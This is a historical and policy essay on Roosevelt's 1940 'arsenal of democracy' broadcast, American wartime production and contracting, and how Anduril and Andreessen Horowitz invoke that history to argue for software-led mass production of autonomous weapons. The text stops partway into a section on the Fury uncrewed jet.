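# The "Arsenal of Democracy" in Anduril's and Andreessen Horowitz's case for defense AI

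## Roosevelt's speech of December 1940

President Franklin D. Roosevelt used the phrase "arsenal of democracy" in a radio broadcast on December 29, 1940, to describe the United States as weapons supplier to the countries fighting the Axis (Germany, Italy and Japan). The phrase later became a name for American wartime production as a whole. Anduril, a weapons company founded in 2017, has used it since 2022 to argue that new, software-led firms should mass-produce autonomous weapons to deter China. Software in these weapons carries out some tasks without continuous human control. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in Anduril, makes a related case under the name American Dynamism. Both firms invite a comparison with the 1940s, so it matters what Roosevelt asked for and whom he asked.

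Roosevelt spoke from the White House at nine on a Sunday evening. More than five hundred American radio stations carried the speech, and A. J. Baime, in *The Arsenal of Democracy*, a history of Detroit's part in the war, calls its audience the largest in radio up to that time. Germany had conquered France that summer and was bombing London as he spoke. The United States was neutral and badly armed. By Baime's count, the Army Air Corps had fewer than 1,300 combat planes, most of them obsolete.

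The country also did not want to fight. In the summer of 1940, six in ten Americans said that staying out of the war should be the nation's first aim, according to fdr4freedoms' *Arming Democracy*, an educational history of the Roosevelt years. Roosevelt had warned publicly in 1937 that unchecked aggression would spread, and John Hillen argues in the Vandenberg Coalition's *An Emerging Global Power* that the backlash taught him to make his case less directly. He had also just won a third term after promising voters, "Your boys are not going to be sent into any foreign wars," as quoted in Macmillan's *From Neutrality to the Arsenal of Democracy*.

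### The case for arming Britain

The State Department printed the official text as *Radio Address Delivered by President Roosevelt From Washington, December 29, 1940*. Roosevelt began by saying that the talk was not about war and that his purpose was to keep Americans out of "a last-ditch war for the preservation of American independence."

Roosevelt argued first from geography. In September the three Axis powers had signed a pact threatening joint action against the United States if it obstructed their expansion. On the Atlantic side, Britain was the main barrier between them and the United States, which had shared that ocean with a friendly navy since the Monroe Doctrine of 1823 declared American opposition to European intervention in the hemisphere. He warned that if Britain fell, the Axis would control Europe, Asia, Africa, Australasia and the high seas. Roosevelt told listeners who trusted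 in the width of the oceans that Africa at one point lay closer to Brazil than Washington did to Denver, and that some planes could already fly from the British Isles to New England and back without refueling.

Besides the danger of invasion, Roosevelt warned that even if nobody attacked the United States, it would have to become, permanently, "a militaristic power on the basis of war economy" to survive alongside the victors. He presented the arsenal as an emergency measure that would spare the country this permanent militarization.

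He then criticized the people who wanted a settlement. He argued that Germany's promises were worthless because it had attacked neighbors it had promised not to attack, and said that "no man can tame a tiger into a kitten by stroking it." A negotiated peace, he said, would be tribute paid to a gang of outlaws, and a huge arms race would follow. He also said that American citizens, "many of them in high places," were doing the dictators' work, mostly without knowing it, though he added that he was not calling them foreign agents.

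Roosevelt then compared the risks of aiding the countries resisting the Axis and of standing by, and the rest of his argument depends on this comparison. He said there was "far less chance" of the United States getting into the war if it did all it could for those countries than if it let them lose and waited to be attacked. He conceded that every course carried some risk. The defenders of Europe were asking for planes, tanks, guns and freighters, he said, not soldiers. Nobody in the government intended to send an army abroad, and listeners could treat any talk of one as "deliberate untruth." He also argued that supplying Britain was no more a breach of neutrality than Sweden and Russia sending steel, ore and oil to Germany.

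Historians still dispute how far Roosevelt believed all this. Emanuele Monaco, whose doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna covers the supply diplomacy of these months, notes that Roosevelt's biographers disagree about whether and when he concluded that only American forces could defeat Germany. The comparison was never cleanly tested, because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than a year later and we can't know what would have happened in 1941 without the aid.

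### What Roosevelt asked of industry

The last third of the broadcast is about production. Established manufacturers of watches, cash registers, sewing machines, lawn mowers and locomotives were already making fuses, shells, pistols and tanks, and Roosevelt credited them with an "industrial genius" for solving production problems. He called for new factories but not for new companies.

Roosevelt said the country could not meet its defense needs just by adding military orders to the work of existing factories. It would have to drop "business as usual" and build "every machine and arsenal and factory that we need." He did not explain who would own the new plants, though he spoke of vast appropriations. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, had started that year to pay for war factories and lease them to private operators.

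Roosevelt knew why owners were hesitating. A company that doubled its capacity for a war might have no use for it afterward. This was a serious worry in 1940, and Roosevelt had opened the broadcast by recalling the winter of 1933, when American industry was grinding to a halt. He replied that peacetime would need all of the new capacity and perhaps more, but a manager could not use that forecast to secure a loan for a new plant. In the same passage he warned that where consumer or luxury goods competed with defense for machines and raw materials, they "must yield." In *The Great Arsenal of Democracy*, the version transcribed from the recording, he softened this as he spoke by adding "and will gladly yield."

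Roosevelt wanted no interruptions to production, whether from strikes by workers or lockouts by employers. The nation "expects and insists," he said, that the two sides settle their differences by voluntary or legal means. In return, the government would protect workers' rights and try to hold down the cost of living. He said a worker was entitled to "the same security of position" as an engineer, a manager or an owner, and that he would ask no one to defend a democracy that did not defend everyone in it against want.

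Roosevelt said the government, with its military experts, would decide how many weapons to send abroad and how many to keep, on the basis of "over-all military necessities." Neither manufacturers nor foreign customers would have a say. The famous sentence comes next: "We must be the great arsenal of democracy." By "we" Roosevelt meant the owners, managers, workers and government employees he had just appealed to, and he pledged the same effort from his own officials.

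After an appeal like Roosevelt's, the government still has to sign contracts to get tanks built. Three contracting terms recur throughout the later argument about Anduril.

A *prime contractor* is a firm that holds a contract directly with the government. It may pass work on to subcontractors. If the Army orders fuses from a watchmaker and the watchmaker buys the springs from another shop, the watchmaker is the prime contractor and the shop is a subcontractor, regardless of their size.

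An *incumbent* is a firm that is already large in its industry, so the term is only useful if the industry is specified. In 1940 General Motors was an incumbent in civilian manufacturing but not in weapons, yet it finished the war as the largest prime contractor by value of output. People who complain about incumbents in defense today usually mean the established weapons companies, which are a different kind of firm from the General Motors of 1940.

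A *cost-plus contract* repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. Suppose a company expects to spend $1 million on a batch of guns and the fee is $60,000. If the work costs $1.3 million, the government pays $1.36 million and the company still earns its $60,000. If the company had agreed to a fixed price of $1.06 million, it would have lost $240,000. Cost-plus terms make sense when nobody knows what a new weapon will cost, since few firms would otherwise take the job. But the supplier has little to gain from keeping costs down, and if the fee is a percentage of costs, it earns more by spending more.

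### Where the phrase came from

The phrase had been used in other senses for decades before Roosevelt's speech. In 1918 the publishing executive Herbert Houston called the free press one of the best weapons in "the arsenal of democracy." In May 1940 the playwright Robert Sherwood, who joined Roosevelt's speechwriters later that year, used "arsenal" literally when he told the *New York Times* that the United States was already "in effect, an arsenal for the democratic Allies."

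In the best-documented account, the phrase reached Roosevelt's broadcast through Jean Monnet, a French businessman who later became a founder of European integration. Churchill had sent him to Washington to help obtain supplies for Britain. Monaco writes that Monnet told friends over dinner at his Washington house that America had to become a "great arsenal, the arsenal of democracy." Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice with easy access to Roosevelt, was there and immediately saw the line's potential. He got Monnet to promise not to use it again and wrote to Roosevelt suggesting it for a fireside chat. Frankfurter had already sent Roosevelt a memorandum by Monnet on Britain's worsening supplies, for which Monaco cites a letter of December 19. Monaco places the dinner a week later, which would leave only a few days before the broadcast.

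*The house that connects France and Germany*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says that Monnet coined the term. That seems too strong, given Sherwood's remark seven months earlier. Other accounts credit Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's close adviser, or William Knudsen, the General Motors executive Roosevelt had brought in to run war production. Several people may well have arrived at much the same words, and more than one may have suggested them to the president. It seems fairly certain that Monnet was using the phrase in December 1940 to get weapons for Britain. He was making a buyer's argument, on behalf of a government that needed more than it could pay for.

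### The objection, and the Lend-Lease Act

Burton Wheeler, a Democratic senator from Montana, answered on the radio within two days. He said the United States had gone from trudging to running along the road to war, and New Zealand newspapers picked up the speech by cable. *On Road to War*, a report in the Papers Past archive, quotes his best-known line, a warning that Americans who lent out their weapons now would "lend or lease American boys tomorrow."

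Wheeler proposed eight points for a negotiated peace. According to Papers Past's *Isolationists Attack Roosevelt*, the first would have given Germany its 1914 borders, with Poland and Czechoslovakia autonomous, and the second would have restored the independence of France, the Netherlands, Norway, Belgium and Denmark. Wheeler also doubted that the United States was in danger of turning to fascism. In *Radio Address by Senator Burton Wheeler (D-MT)*, he insisted that neither Hitler nor Stalin nor Mussolini would capture the American imagination, and he used Roosevelt's own words from 1937 against him by pointing to the third of the population that was "ill-fed, ill-housed and ill-clad."

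Wheeler went further in a later speech, telling his audience that the War Department had ordered 4.5 million identification tags for soldiers and was seeking bids on 1.5 million caskets, and asking whom the caskets were for. The speech, *America First Committee Speech*, is often dated September 1940, but Wheeler mentions announcements of January 30, 1941, so he must have given it during the Lend-Lease debate or later.

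Wheeler and Roosevelt both said they wanted to keep Americans out of the fighting. They disagreed about whether arming one side was a substitute for joining the war or a first step toward it and, more fundamentally, about whether Hitler would keep any bargain he made. Roosevelt had much the better evidence about Hitler, since Germany had broken one assurance after another. Wheeler could fairly say later that American soldiers did go to war, but they went after Japan attacked an American base, which doesn't establish that the lending led them there.

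Since 1939 countries at war had been able to buy American arms if they paid cash and shipped the goods themselves, and the trade was already large. When France fell in June 1940, it had more than $600 million of American orders outstanding, mostly for aircraft, so Baime's statement that no legitimate munitions industry existed in the United States at this time needs qualifying. Monaco describes how Monnet and his colleague Arthur Purvis rushed to transfer the French orders to Britain. In September Roosevelt traded fifty old destroyers for the use of British bases. By the end of the year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arsenal of Democracy*, Britain lacked the capital to pay for the war materials it needed.

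Roosevelt's way around this was to lend the weapons. Days after the broadcast, he explained to reporters how repayment might work, according to a press account held by the National Library of New Zealand. One gun might come back unfired, another might need relining, and a third might take a direct hit and need replacing. Senator Robert Taft, a Republican opponent, compared lending arms to lending chewing gum, because nobody would want it back. The Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, said the plan might also extend to Greece and China, but admitted that there was not enough for everyone.

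The bill went to the House on January 10, 1941, as H.R. 1776. The House passed it on February 8 by 260 votes to 165 and the Senate on March 8 by 60 to 31, and Roosevelt signed it three days later. The act, as quoted in the introduction to Roosevelt's *Arsenal of Democracy Address*, let the president "sell, transfer title to, exchange, lease, lend, or otherwise dispose of" war materials to any country whose defense he judged vital to that of the United States. Britain eventually received more than $31 billion in military aid, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Roosevelt announces aid for Britain*.

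The act also let Washington order and pay for weapons that foreign governments had previously bought directly from American firms. The president chose who got them, much as he had said he would in December. In a speech on March 15, Roosevelt called the decision the end of any attempt at appeasement and promised to send every plane and every other instrument of war that the country could spare. He described full production as still to come, saying the democracies would prove that dictatorships could not win "when our production output is in full swing."

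## How American industry armed the Allies

When Congress passed Lend-Lease, it authorized the United States to supply more weapons than the country had. The military historian Alan Gropman writes in *Industrial Mobilization* that soldiers on maneuvers in 1939 and 1940 carried broomsticks in place of rifles and used trucks in place of tanks. By the end of the war, American industry had produced 296,000 aircraft, 86,000 tanks and 76,000 ships, according to the economists Paul Rhode, James Snyder and Koleman Strumpf (2001). Private companies did most of the manufacturing, while the federal government bought the weapons and paid for most of the new factories.

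### Placing the orders

Army and Navy officers placed most of the orders. Before the war, they advertised for a fixed quantity of a specified item, took sealed bids, and gave the contract to the lowest qualified bidder. This worked well for boots but badly for a bomber that nobody had yet made in quantity. Laws of June 28 and July 2, 1940, let officers choose a company, negotiate a contract that covered its costs plus a fixed fee, and pay before delivery. In the year to June 1940, 87 percent of the War Department's purchasing went through advertised bidding, but over the next eight months 74 percent went through negotiation.

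A series of civilian boards coordinated the buyers. Roosevelt began with an advisory commission in May 1940, followed it with the Office of Production Management, and created the War Production Board in January 1942. The War Production Board mostly left the buying to the Army and Navy, but it decided who got scarce materials and which civilian production had to stop. Gropman counts four mobilization agencies that failed before Pearl Harbor. The final supervising body, the Office of War Mobilization, started only in May 1943, a few months before production peaked.

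### Who paid for the factories, and who took the risk

A company with an order might still lack a plant to fill it. Banks would not lend without orders, the military would not order from a firm without a plant, and the firm could not build a plant without a loan. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender created during the Depression, had to find a way around this, and its first attempt failed.

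In June 1940 Knudsen, the General Motors executive, asked the lender to finance a plant near Cincinnati where Curtiss-Wright, the country's largest aircraft manufacturer, would build more than 12,000 engines a year. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*, a 2026 history of the Defense Plant Corporation, gives the terms. The lender would advance the plant's full cost at 3 percent interest. Curtiss-Wright would repay the principal only by giving up $800 of the price of each engine, and would own the plant after the war.

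At 12,000 engines a year, repayment would come to $9.6 million annually. If the orders stopped after one year, the repayments would stop too, and the lender would have a mortgage on a factory that nobody needed. If the orders continued, the company would end up with a factory that the government had paid for through engine prices.

Curtiss-Wright turned the offer down anyway. One explanation is that aircraft companies feared the orders would end before the plants had paid for themselves. Another is that the law capped the company's profit at 8 percent of the contract price, and the $800 payments would have inflated its profit on paper. The second explanation seems better, because under the loan the lender already bore most of the risk that orders would end early.

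Clifford Durr, the lender's general counsel, thought the government should own any plant it paid for. In August 1940 the lender set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, that worked on this principle, and Curtiss-Wright came back to it for financing in 1941.

Under the corporation's standard lease, the government paid for the building and machines and kept title to them. The company supplied the managers, ran the plant and held an option to buy it after the war. If peace came early, the government was left with an empty factory. The company had to pay to keep the factory if it turned out to be valuable in peacetime. The company was also supposed to bear the loss if the plant ran badly, but a firm that sold its engines on cost-plus terms could recover its extra costs from the Army. The economic historian Robert Higgs, in an essay for the Future of Freedom Foundation, says that contractors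 bore little or no risk, and he is probably close to right about firms with both a government plant and a cost-plus contract.

The military told the corporation which plants it wanted, paid part of the cost and promised to reimburse the rest as Congress voted the money. The corporation's staff aimed to act on each request within 24 hours. Its auditors later complained that it had disregarded costs and could not determine exactly how much it had invested in each plant.

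Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf estimate that public money paid for about two-thirds of all investment in manufacturing plant and equipment during the war, including 1,595 new plants. Higgs gives the same share and puts the public spending at more than $17 billion. American Affairs credits two-thirds to the Defense Plant Corporation alone, which is inconsistent with these figures. The corporation's plants cost $9.2 billion, a little over a third of the total if $17 billion was two-thirds. The Army, the Navy and other agencies financed the remaining public plants.

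Congress also let companies that built defense plants with their own money write off the cost on their taxes over five years. Companies used this tax break for about $6.5 billion of facilities, mostly small projects. Many executives still refused to gamble on wartime demand. Eugene Grace of Bethlehem Steel agreed that the country needed more steel plants, but said of his own company that "we are not warranted in spending our stockholders' money."

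### Rationing materials and limiting profits

New factories needed machine tools (the lathes, grinders and milling machines that shape metal parts), and the firms that made them were mostly small. They remembered the War Department canceling their contracts after the First World War. To reassure them, the Defense Plant Corporation ordered tools before anyone had a use for them and advanced 30 percent of the price in cash. These "pool orders" covered nearly half of the machine tools made in the United States from 1941 to 1945.

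Metal was harder to obtain. At first the government issued priority ratings, which gave a company a place in line but didn't guarantee it any metal. Companies hoarded what they could get. In January 1942 a War Department official protested that the Navy was still putting aluminum into soda fountains. That March two officers warned of "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns, planes without bomb sights." Higgs quotes their complaint in an article for the Independent Institute.

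The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this scramble in the second quarter of 1943. The War Production Board divided the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminum among the military services and other agencies. Each agency divided its share among its prime contractors, who passed part of it on to their subcontractors. An order now came with a right to a set amount of metal. According to *The Production Record*, the chapter on manufacturing in the official history of the Army Air Forces, aluminum shortages delayed aircraft production only in isolated cases after that summer.

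In October 1940 Congress replaced the prewar profit caps on defense contracts with a tax on excess profits, roughly those above a company's prewar earnings or above a set return on its capital. From 1942 officials could also renegotiate contracts and take back profits they judged excessive. Renegotiation suited weapons whose costs fell quickly, because a fair price for the first hundred planes could be far too high for the next thousand.

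Companies still made good profits. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought this was necessary, because in a capitalist country "you have got to let business make money out of the process." Corporate profits after tax reached $9.9 billion in 1944, more than twice the 1939 figure, according to The New Republic's *Profits by the Billion*.

### Who got the contracts

A small number of companies received most of this business, especially at the start. The Army and Navy awarded more than $11 billion in prime contracts from June through December 1940. Twenty firms got 60 percent of that money and a hundred firms got 86.4 percent, according to the War Production Board's official history, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII*.

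Time magazine published a similar count for the year to May 1941, in which six corporations held 31.3 percent of $9.8 billion in supply contracts and another fifty held 43 percent. A wartime report quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Is small business hurt by industrial mobilization?* (2020) compares those 56 firms with the country's 184,230 manufacturing establishments. Some 6,000 others had prime contracts and about 4,000 had subcontracts, which leaves 174,000 with neither.

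Procurement officers had practical reasons for this. Congressional investigators had reminded them that they were personally responsible for the contracts they placed. One large order with a well-known firm was less likely to go wrong, and easier to defend if it did, than twenty orders with little-known firms. In addition, many early orders were for ships, aircraft and explosives, which few companies knew how to make. Of the six biggest contractors on *Time*'s list, two were shipyards and a third, Bethlehem Steel, also built ships.

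Some officials wanted to go further. In May 1942 Philip Reed, the head of General Electric, then working at the War Production Board, suggested closing small firms and moving their workers, tools and materials to large plants, with the government covering the closed firms' fixed costs. Heath describes the proposal in the notes to *American War Mobilization and the Use of Small Manufacturers, 1939-1943* (1972). Heath concludes that the government never used small manufacturers effectively.

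Congress tried to correct this in June 1942 by creating the Smaller War Plants Corporation to find military work for small firms. Small plants' share of Army prime contracts averaged 13 percent before 1944 and reached 22 percent only late that year, while their share of the Navy's rose from 8 to 24 percent, according to the corporation's *Sixteenth Progress Report* (1945). When the Army urgently needed artillery shells in November 1944, the agency found 237 small plants in ten working days. By January the Army had scheduled contracts for 26 of them and 26 other small plants, but three-quarters of the money was due to go to 75 large plants.

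Orders were less concentrated over the whole war than in 1940, but they were still heavily concentrated. Of $175 billion in prime contracts from 1940 to 1944, a hundred companies received two-thirds and five received 20 percent, according to Kaen's *World War II prime defence contractors* (2011). General Motors alone received nearly 8 percent. These figures overstate how much of the work the large firms did themselves because they exclude subcontracts, which accounted for around 30 percent of airframe weight in aircraft production.

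In January 1946, the Smaller War Plants Corporation reported in *Economic Concentration and World War II* that firms with fewer than 500 employees had accounted for 52 percent of total manufacturing in 1939 but only 32 percent in 1944. Time, covering the report that year, wrote that the 250 largest corporations were operating two-thirds of the country's manufacturing facilities by value, including $8.9 billion of government-financed plant, which they had options to buy. The magazine also noted that the data stopped in 1944, before the government sold its surplus plants and many small businesses reopened.

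Kaen looked for favoritism by comparing the share prices of prime contractors with those of other firms in the same industries, and found little evidence of it. This is useful evidence that investors in the big contractors did not get unusual gains, but we can learn little from it about small manufacturers, most of which had no publicly traded shares.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, west of Detroit, is the best-known factory of the American war effort, and Anduril invokes it too. The government first asked Ford only to make parts for the B-24, a heavy bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft, and other plants would assemble the planes. Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, insisted on building the whole plane, according to *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* in The Washtenaw Voice. Work on the site began in spring 1941. The Defense Plant Corporation paid for the plant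 and leased it to Ford.

Ford set up a full assembly line from the beginning, while the aircraft companies were still moving away from building planes by hand. It started production later than most of them and needed more of their help than it had expected. The plant completed just 56 planes in 1942, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Car makers could freeze a model for a year or more and build expensive tooling around it, but the Army kept changing the B-24, and each change could require altering the tools too.

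The plant eventually worked as Sorensen had promised. By March 1944 it was producing a bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. Ford's price for a B-24 fell from $238,000 to $137,000 over two years, Don Sherman writes in a local newspaper. The plant produced 8,685 bombers in total, including 1,893 shipped as kits for assembly elsewhere, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Ford was planning for 650 a month when the government cut the order because the war against Japan required the newer B-29.

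The Army partly solved this by having assembly lines turn out a standard model and leaving later changes to separate modification centers, which added armor, guns, radios or fuel tanks for particular theaters. At their peak these centers employed more than 45,000 people. Even when a factory finished a bomber every hour, each one might need hundreds more hours of work before it could fight.

Because Ford leased Willow Run, it did not have to keep the plant after the war. Ford chose not to buy it, so the government had to find another user, and the car company Kaiser-Frazer moved in.

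### Newcomers and established firms

The wartime manufacturers are hard to sort into incumbents and newcomers. Ford was a giant carmaker but new to building bombers. The aircraft companies knew how to build planes but were small. At the end of 1938, the five leading airframe makers employed an average of 3,500 people each. Five years later, they averaged more than 100,000. Eleven aircraft companies established before the war built 77 percent of the planes, according to Air Force Magazine's *Who Built the Airplanes?* (2009). Willow Run's bombers made up less than 3 percent of the total by number, though a good deal more by weight.

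The car makers' mass-production methods mattered, but the aircraft companies adopted them too. Consolidated's San Diego plant cut the labor needed for a B-24 airframe from 24,800 hours in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later.

Henry Kaiser, a construction contractor who had helped build Hoover Dam, is a better example of an outsider because he had almost no experience of shipbuilding. In December 1940 Britain ordered sixty cargo ships, half of them from a yard that Kaiser and his partners had yet to build in Richmond, California. His yards went on to mass-produce Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, by welding together large prefabricated sections. Though new to shipbuilding, Kaiser had a large, established business with experience of federal contracts, and he received public money for his yards.

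New entrants had a harder time where an incumbent controlled the supply. Alcoa had made all the country's raw aluminum since 1888, and officials relied on its assurances that it could meet demand. In 1941 they decided to give half the planned new capacity to other firms. Defense Plant Corporation staff had a deal ready with one of these firms, Reynolds Metals, but Jesse Jones, the head of the parent agency, took over the talks and negotiated with Alcoa instead.

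Under Jones's proposed terms, Alcoa would build all the new capacity, and Reynolds would operate a sixth of it. Alcoa would keep 15 percent of the net profits from the government's plants, and the government would cover any losses. One official defended relying on Alcoa, the established producer, by saying, "Our job is to get the materials." But the negotiations and the dispute that followed took months, and less than a tenth of the new capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

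Large contracts did not necessarily make an industry more concentrated. In *Industrial Concentration and World War II*, Reichardt (1975) found that wartime buying had not increased concentration in the aircraft industry. He measured concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of sales or assets and adding the results. An industry of four equal firms scores 2,500, while one split 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent scores 5,200. His finding is compatible with the Smaller War Plants Corporation's figures, since small manufacturers as a whole could lose share while the companies within one fast-growing industry kept roughly the same relative sizes.

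### Who deserves the credit

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives most of the credit to business leaders, and its heroes are Knudsen and Kaiser. Herman argues that they succeeded because Washington let people who understood production organize it, and because companies had a chance to profit. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) gives the central role to government, through its plants, regulations, taxes and seizures of companies. Wilson describes business and government as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners." He also describes how the National Association of Manufacturers promoted the free-enterprise version of events during the war, with a "Production for Victory" tour in 1942 and corporate radio advertising.

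The way the plants were financed supports Wilson's argument. Executives such as Grace said openly that they would not build at their own expense, and companies did not expand on this scale until the government took the risk of owning plants that might end up unwanted. American Affairs makes a similar case for the lawyers who designed the leases and argues that Knudsen did not know enough about finance or bureaucracy for the job.

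Wilson's account has weak points too. In a review of the book, the economist Thomas Duncan (2017) objects that Wilson plays down the power of large corporations by stressing subcontractors, though big firms dominated the prime contracts. Businessmen also headed many of the agencies that Wilson counts as government.

Herman's account of what happened inside the factories is better supported. Monthly airframe output per worker rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944, and public ownership of the buildings doesn't explain that. *The Production Record* credits new production techniques above any other factor, and lists the time companies needed to train enough managers among the main limits on how fast they could expand. With enough money, a plant could be built in a year, but Ford, which had the money, the plant and some of the best production engineers in the country, didn't build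 bombers at its planned rate until 1944.

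## What Anduril and Andreessen Horowitz argue

Anduril took up Roosevelt's phrase in June 2022, a little over three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022), an article condensed from a longer mission document of the same name, co-founder Trae Stephens said the problem was the way the Pentagon buys weapons. By 2024 Anduril was stressing a different problem, that the United States could not build enough of them. Andreessen Horowitz started from a broader claim, that startups do better than government, and moved toward Anduril's position over several years.

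### The case against the procurement system

Stephens argued that "only superior military technology can credibly deter war" and that American defense companies were losing the ability to build it. He dated the decline to the 1960s, when Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, ran the Defense Department and introduced a system for planning and budgeting weapons programs years ahead. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document*, Anduril argued that McNamara put efficiency and predictability first because he did not expect the Soviet Union to out-innovate the United States.

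Before McNamara, several teams often worked on the same problem by different methods. His department cut the duplicates and left one team on each project, according to a summary of the document by the Niskanen Center think tank. Competition shrank again after 1993, when Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry warned weapons companies of budget cuts and urged them to merge. By 2022, Stephens wrote, the ten largest defense companies took around 80 percent or more of the industry's revenue, and nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts had only one bidder.

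In Stephens's account, a defense company waits for the government to specify what it wants, then bills taxpayers for every hour of work, long before it has a working product. If the project runs late, officials can either cancel it and lose billions of dollars or spend more to rescue it. Stephens expected them to spend more, which leaves the company with little to fear from delay.

He also argued that these companies have little reason to invest in new ideas. He wrote that they spend 1 to 4 percent of revenue on their own research and development, compared with 10 to 20 percent at major technology companies and 40 percent or more at technology startups.

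The research figures count only what companies spend from their own funds, but the government pays for most weapons research through contracts. A low percentage therefore mainly reflects who is paying, not how much research gets done. Startups also have small revenues, so 40 percent of revenue may not be much money. Who pays still matters to Stephens's argument, because a company spending its own money has a better reason to abandon a bad project. His argument is weaker on timing, since Army and Navy officers were already signing cost-plus contracts in 1940, and the contracts alone can't explain a decline that began twenty years later.

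Stephens proposed four principles for new defense companies:

- **Outpace the threat.** Companies should develop products quickly at their own expense and sell them off the shelf. Stephens cited a Pentagon official's 2018 estimate that the United States took 16 years on average to turn an idea into a usable weapon, while China took under seven.
- **Build to the mission, not to a specification.** Engineers should study the military's problem and devise their own solution.
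- **Put software first.** Companies should release a basic version early, see where it fails and keep improving it in use.
- **Control defense budgets.** Private research money, unmanned systems and more competition should let the military do more for less.

### What Anduril asks of the government

The longer document makes five recommendations, most of them about how the Pentagon awards contracts. Anduril wanted large programs devoted to software, with software companies as prime contractors. It wanted officials to judge competitions by how products perform rather than by written proposals, to give the winner a substantial contract quickly, and to reopen large programs to new bidders often. It asked for faster contracting to help companies across the "valley of death," the gap between a working prototype and a production order, in which a small company can run out of money. It also recommended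 making better use of existing programs.

The remaining recommendation was about data rights, meaning the government's rights to use, change or share the software and designs it buys. Anduril proposed that suppliers keep more of these rights on small programs and the government get more control on large ones. Because a supplier that keeps the rights can become very hard to replace, Anduril also proposed requiring common interfaces, so that one company's product can connect to another's. The military would then find it easier to replace a whole product, but it still could not hire a second company to repair the first one's software.

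These changes would mostly help Anduril, though frequent rebidding would also threaten any program it had already won. According to Acquisition Talk, the list notably omits a request for money that officials could move between projects, even though Anduril had blamed McNamara's budgeting system.

Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told a House subcommittee in September 2023 that rebuilding the arsenal would differ from the effort of the 1940s. The country should use market principles, he said in *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (2023), and could not rebuild the arsenal through "massive new government organizations, unconstrained resource allocations, or centralized industrial policy."

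The difficulty is that a weapons market has one main domestic customer. Schimpf conceded that aircraft carriers would never have a true market, but he thought sensors, satellites, undersea drones, air defenses and precision munitions could have one if the government soon offered large production contracts. Companies would build working products at their own expense, compete in what he called "bake-offs," and lose the business later if someone made a better product. He thought that getting money for a prototype had become easy and that the remaining problem was getting from prototype to production.

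Schimpf also said the country must "reboot" the system that created the arsenal of democracy. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony, because that system relied on large government bodies such as the War Production Board and the Defense Plant Corporation, while he proposed that the government supply the orders and private investors pay for the factories.

### From better technology to more weapons

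In August 2024 Anduril published a second paper, *Rebuild the Arsenal*. Christian Brose, the company's chief strategy officer, repeated most of it that December to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024). Stephens had said that superior technology deters war, whereas Brose said that deterrence depends on an industrial base able to make "orders of magnitude more weapons."

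He began by saying that war games suggested the United States would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of war with China, and that replacing them would take years. The country might be ready for the first day, he said, but it was "utterly unprepared for day 30, let alone day 300."

The paper's footnotes cite a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a war game run for the same House committee. The claim is about particular weapons, mostly long-range missiles. The 2024 budget request included only 118 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles and 34 Tomahawk cruise missiles. War games depend on their designers' assumptions, but Brose also had evidence from the war in Ukraine, which used up the American inventory of Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in several months. The manufacturer had to bring workers out of retirement to make more, and the estimated wait for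 new missiles was two to three years.

Brose blamed "exquisite" systems, Anduril's term for very capable, costly weapons built slowly and in small numbers. He argued that after the Cold War, American planners did not expect to lose many weapons in combat, so they bought fewer and better ones. Because new designs were rare, officials added every requirement they could think of to each one. Established weapons companies had no reason to object, because complicated products kept competitors out and cost-plus contracts passed the extra expense to the government.

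Brose argues that more money would not solve this quickly, even with a national effort like that of the Second World War. He says Ford could build B-24s at Willow Run because the bomber was "more similar than dissimilar to commercial products," but a Ford plant today could never build the B-21 stealth bomber. He probably makes the B-24 sound easier to build than it was, given how long Ford took to reach its planned production rate, but the B-21 is clearly much less like a car than the B-24 was.

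By one estimate, China had more than two hundred times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. Brose concluded that the United States could not win a contest in building traditional weapons and should add large numbers of cheaper, autonomous ones. He wanted to keep the exquisite systems, and told reporters when Anduril announced its factory plan that the company would build "supplementary capabilities," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril Unveils Plans for Huge 'Arsenal' Factory to Build Autonomous Weapons*.

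He used Tesla, which had increased its output 23-fold in seven years, as a model of production. One Tesla factory made four to five thousand cars a week at $37,000 each, he said, while full production of the JASSM-ER, an extended-range air-launched cruise missile, was 525 a year at $1.35 million each. The gap partly reflects demand. Tesla could sell hundreds of thousands of cars, whereas a missile maker has few customers and sizes its production line for the orders it expects. Even with a better design, a company would not build a line for 50,000 missiles if the Air Force planned to buy 500.

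### How software is supposed to simplify the hardware

Brose's central technical claim is that autonomy software lets engineers use simpler hardware. His clearest example is air defense. The military has few trained operators, so each sensor has to cover a long range, which makes it expensive. Anduril's Lattice software combines data from many sensors without needing an operator to interpret each one. A commander can then cover the same area with many cheap, short-range sensors instead.

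Engineers should therefore also use commercial parts wherever they can. Brose said nearly 90 percent of Anduril's products could be made with commercially available components and materials. Engineers should also design for workers without specialized skills, as he said the original arsenal had done with "Rosie the Riveter." For an experimental Air Force vehicle, Anduril replaced the usual cast-metal fuel tank with one made by a process used for large toys. It formed the airframe with the kind of heated press used to make fiberglass bathtubs, so any company that can make a bathtub could become a supplier.

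Fury, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside the Air Force's piloted fighters, shows how the rules apply to a larger weapon. Brose described four choices:

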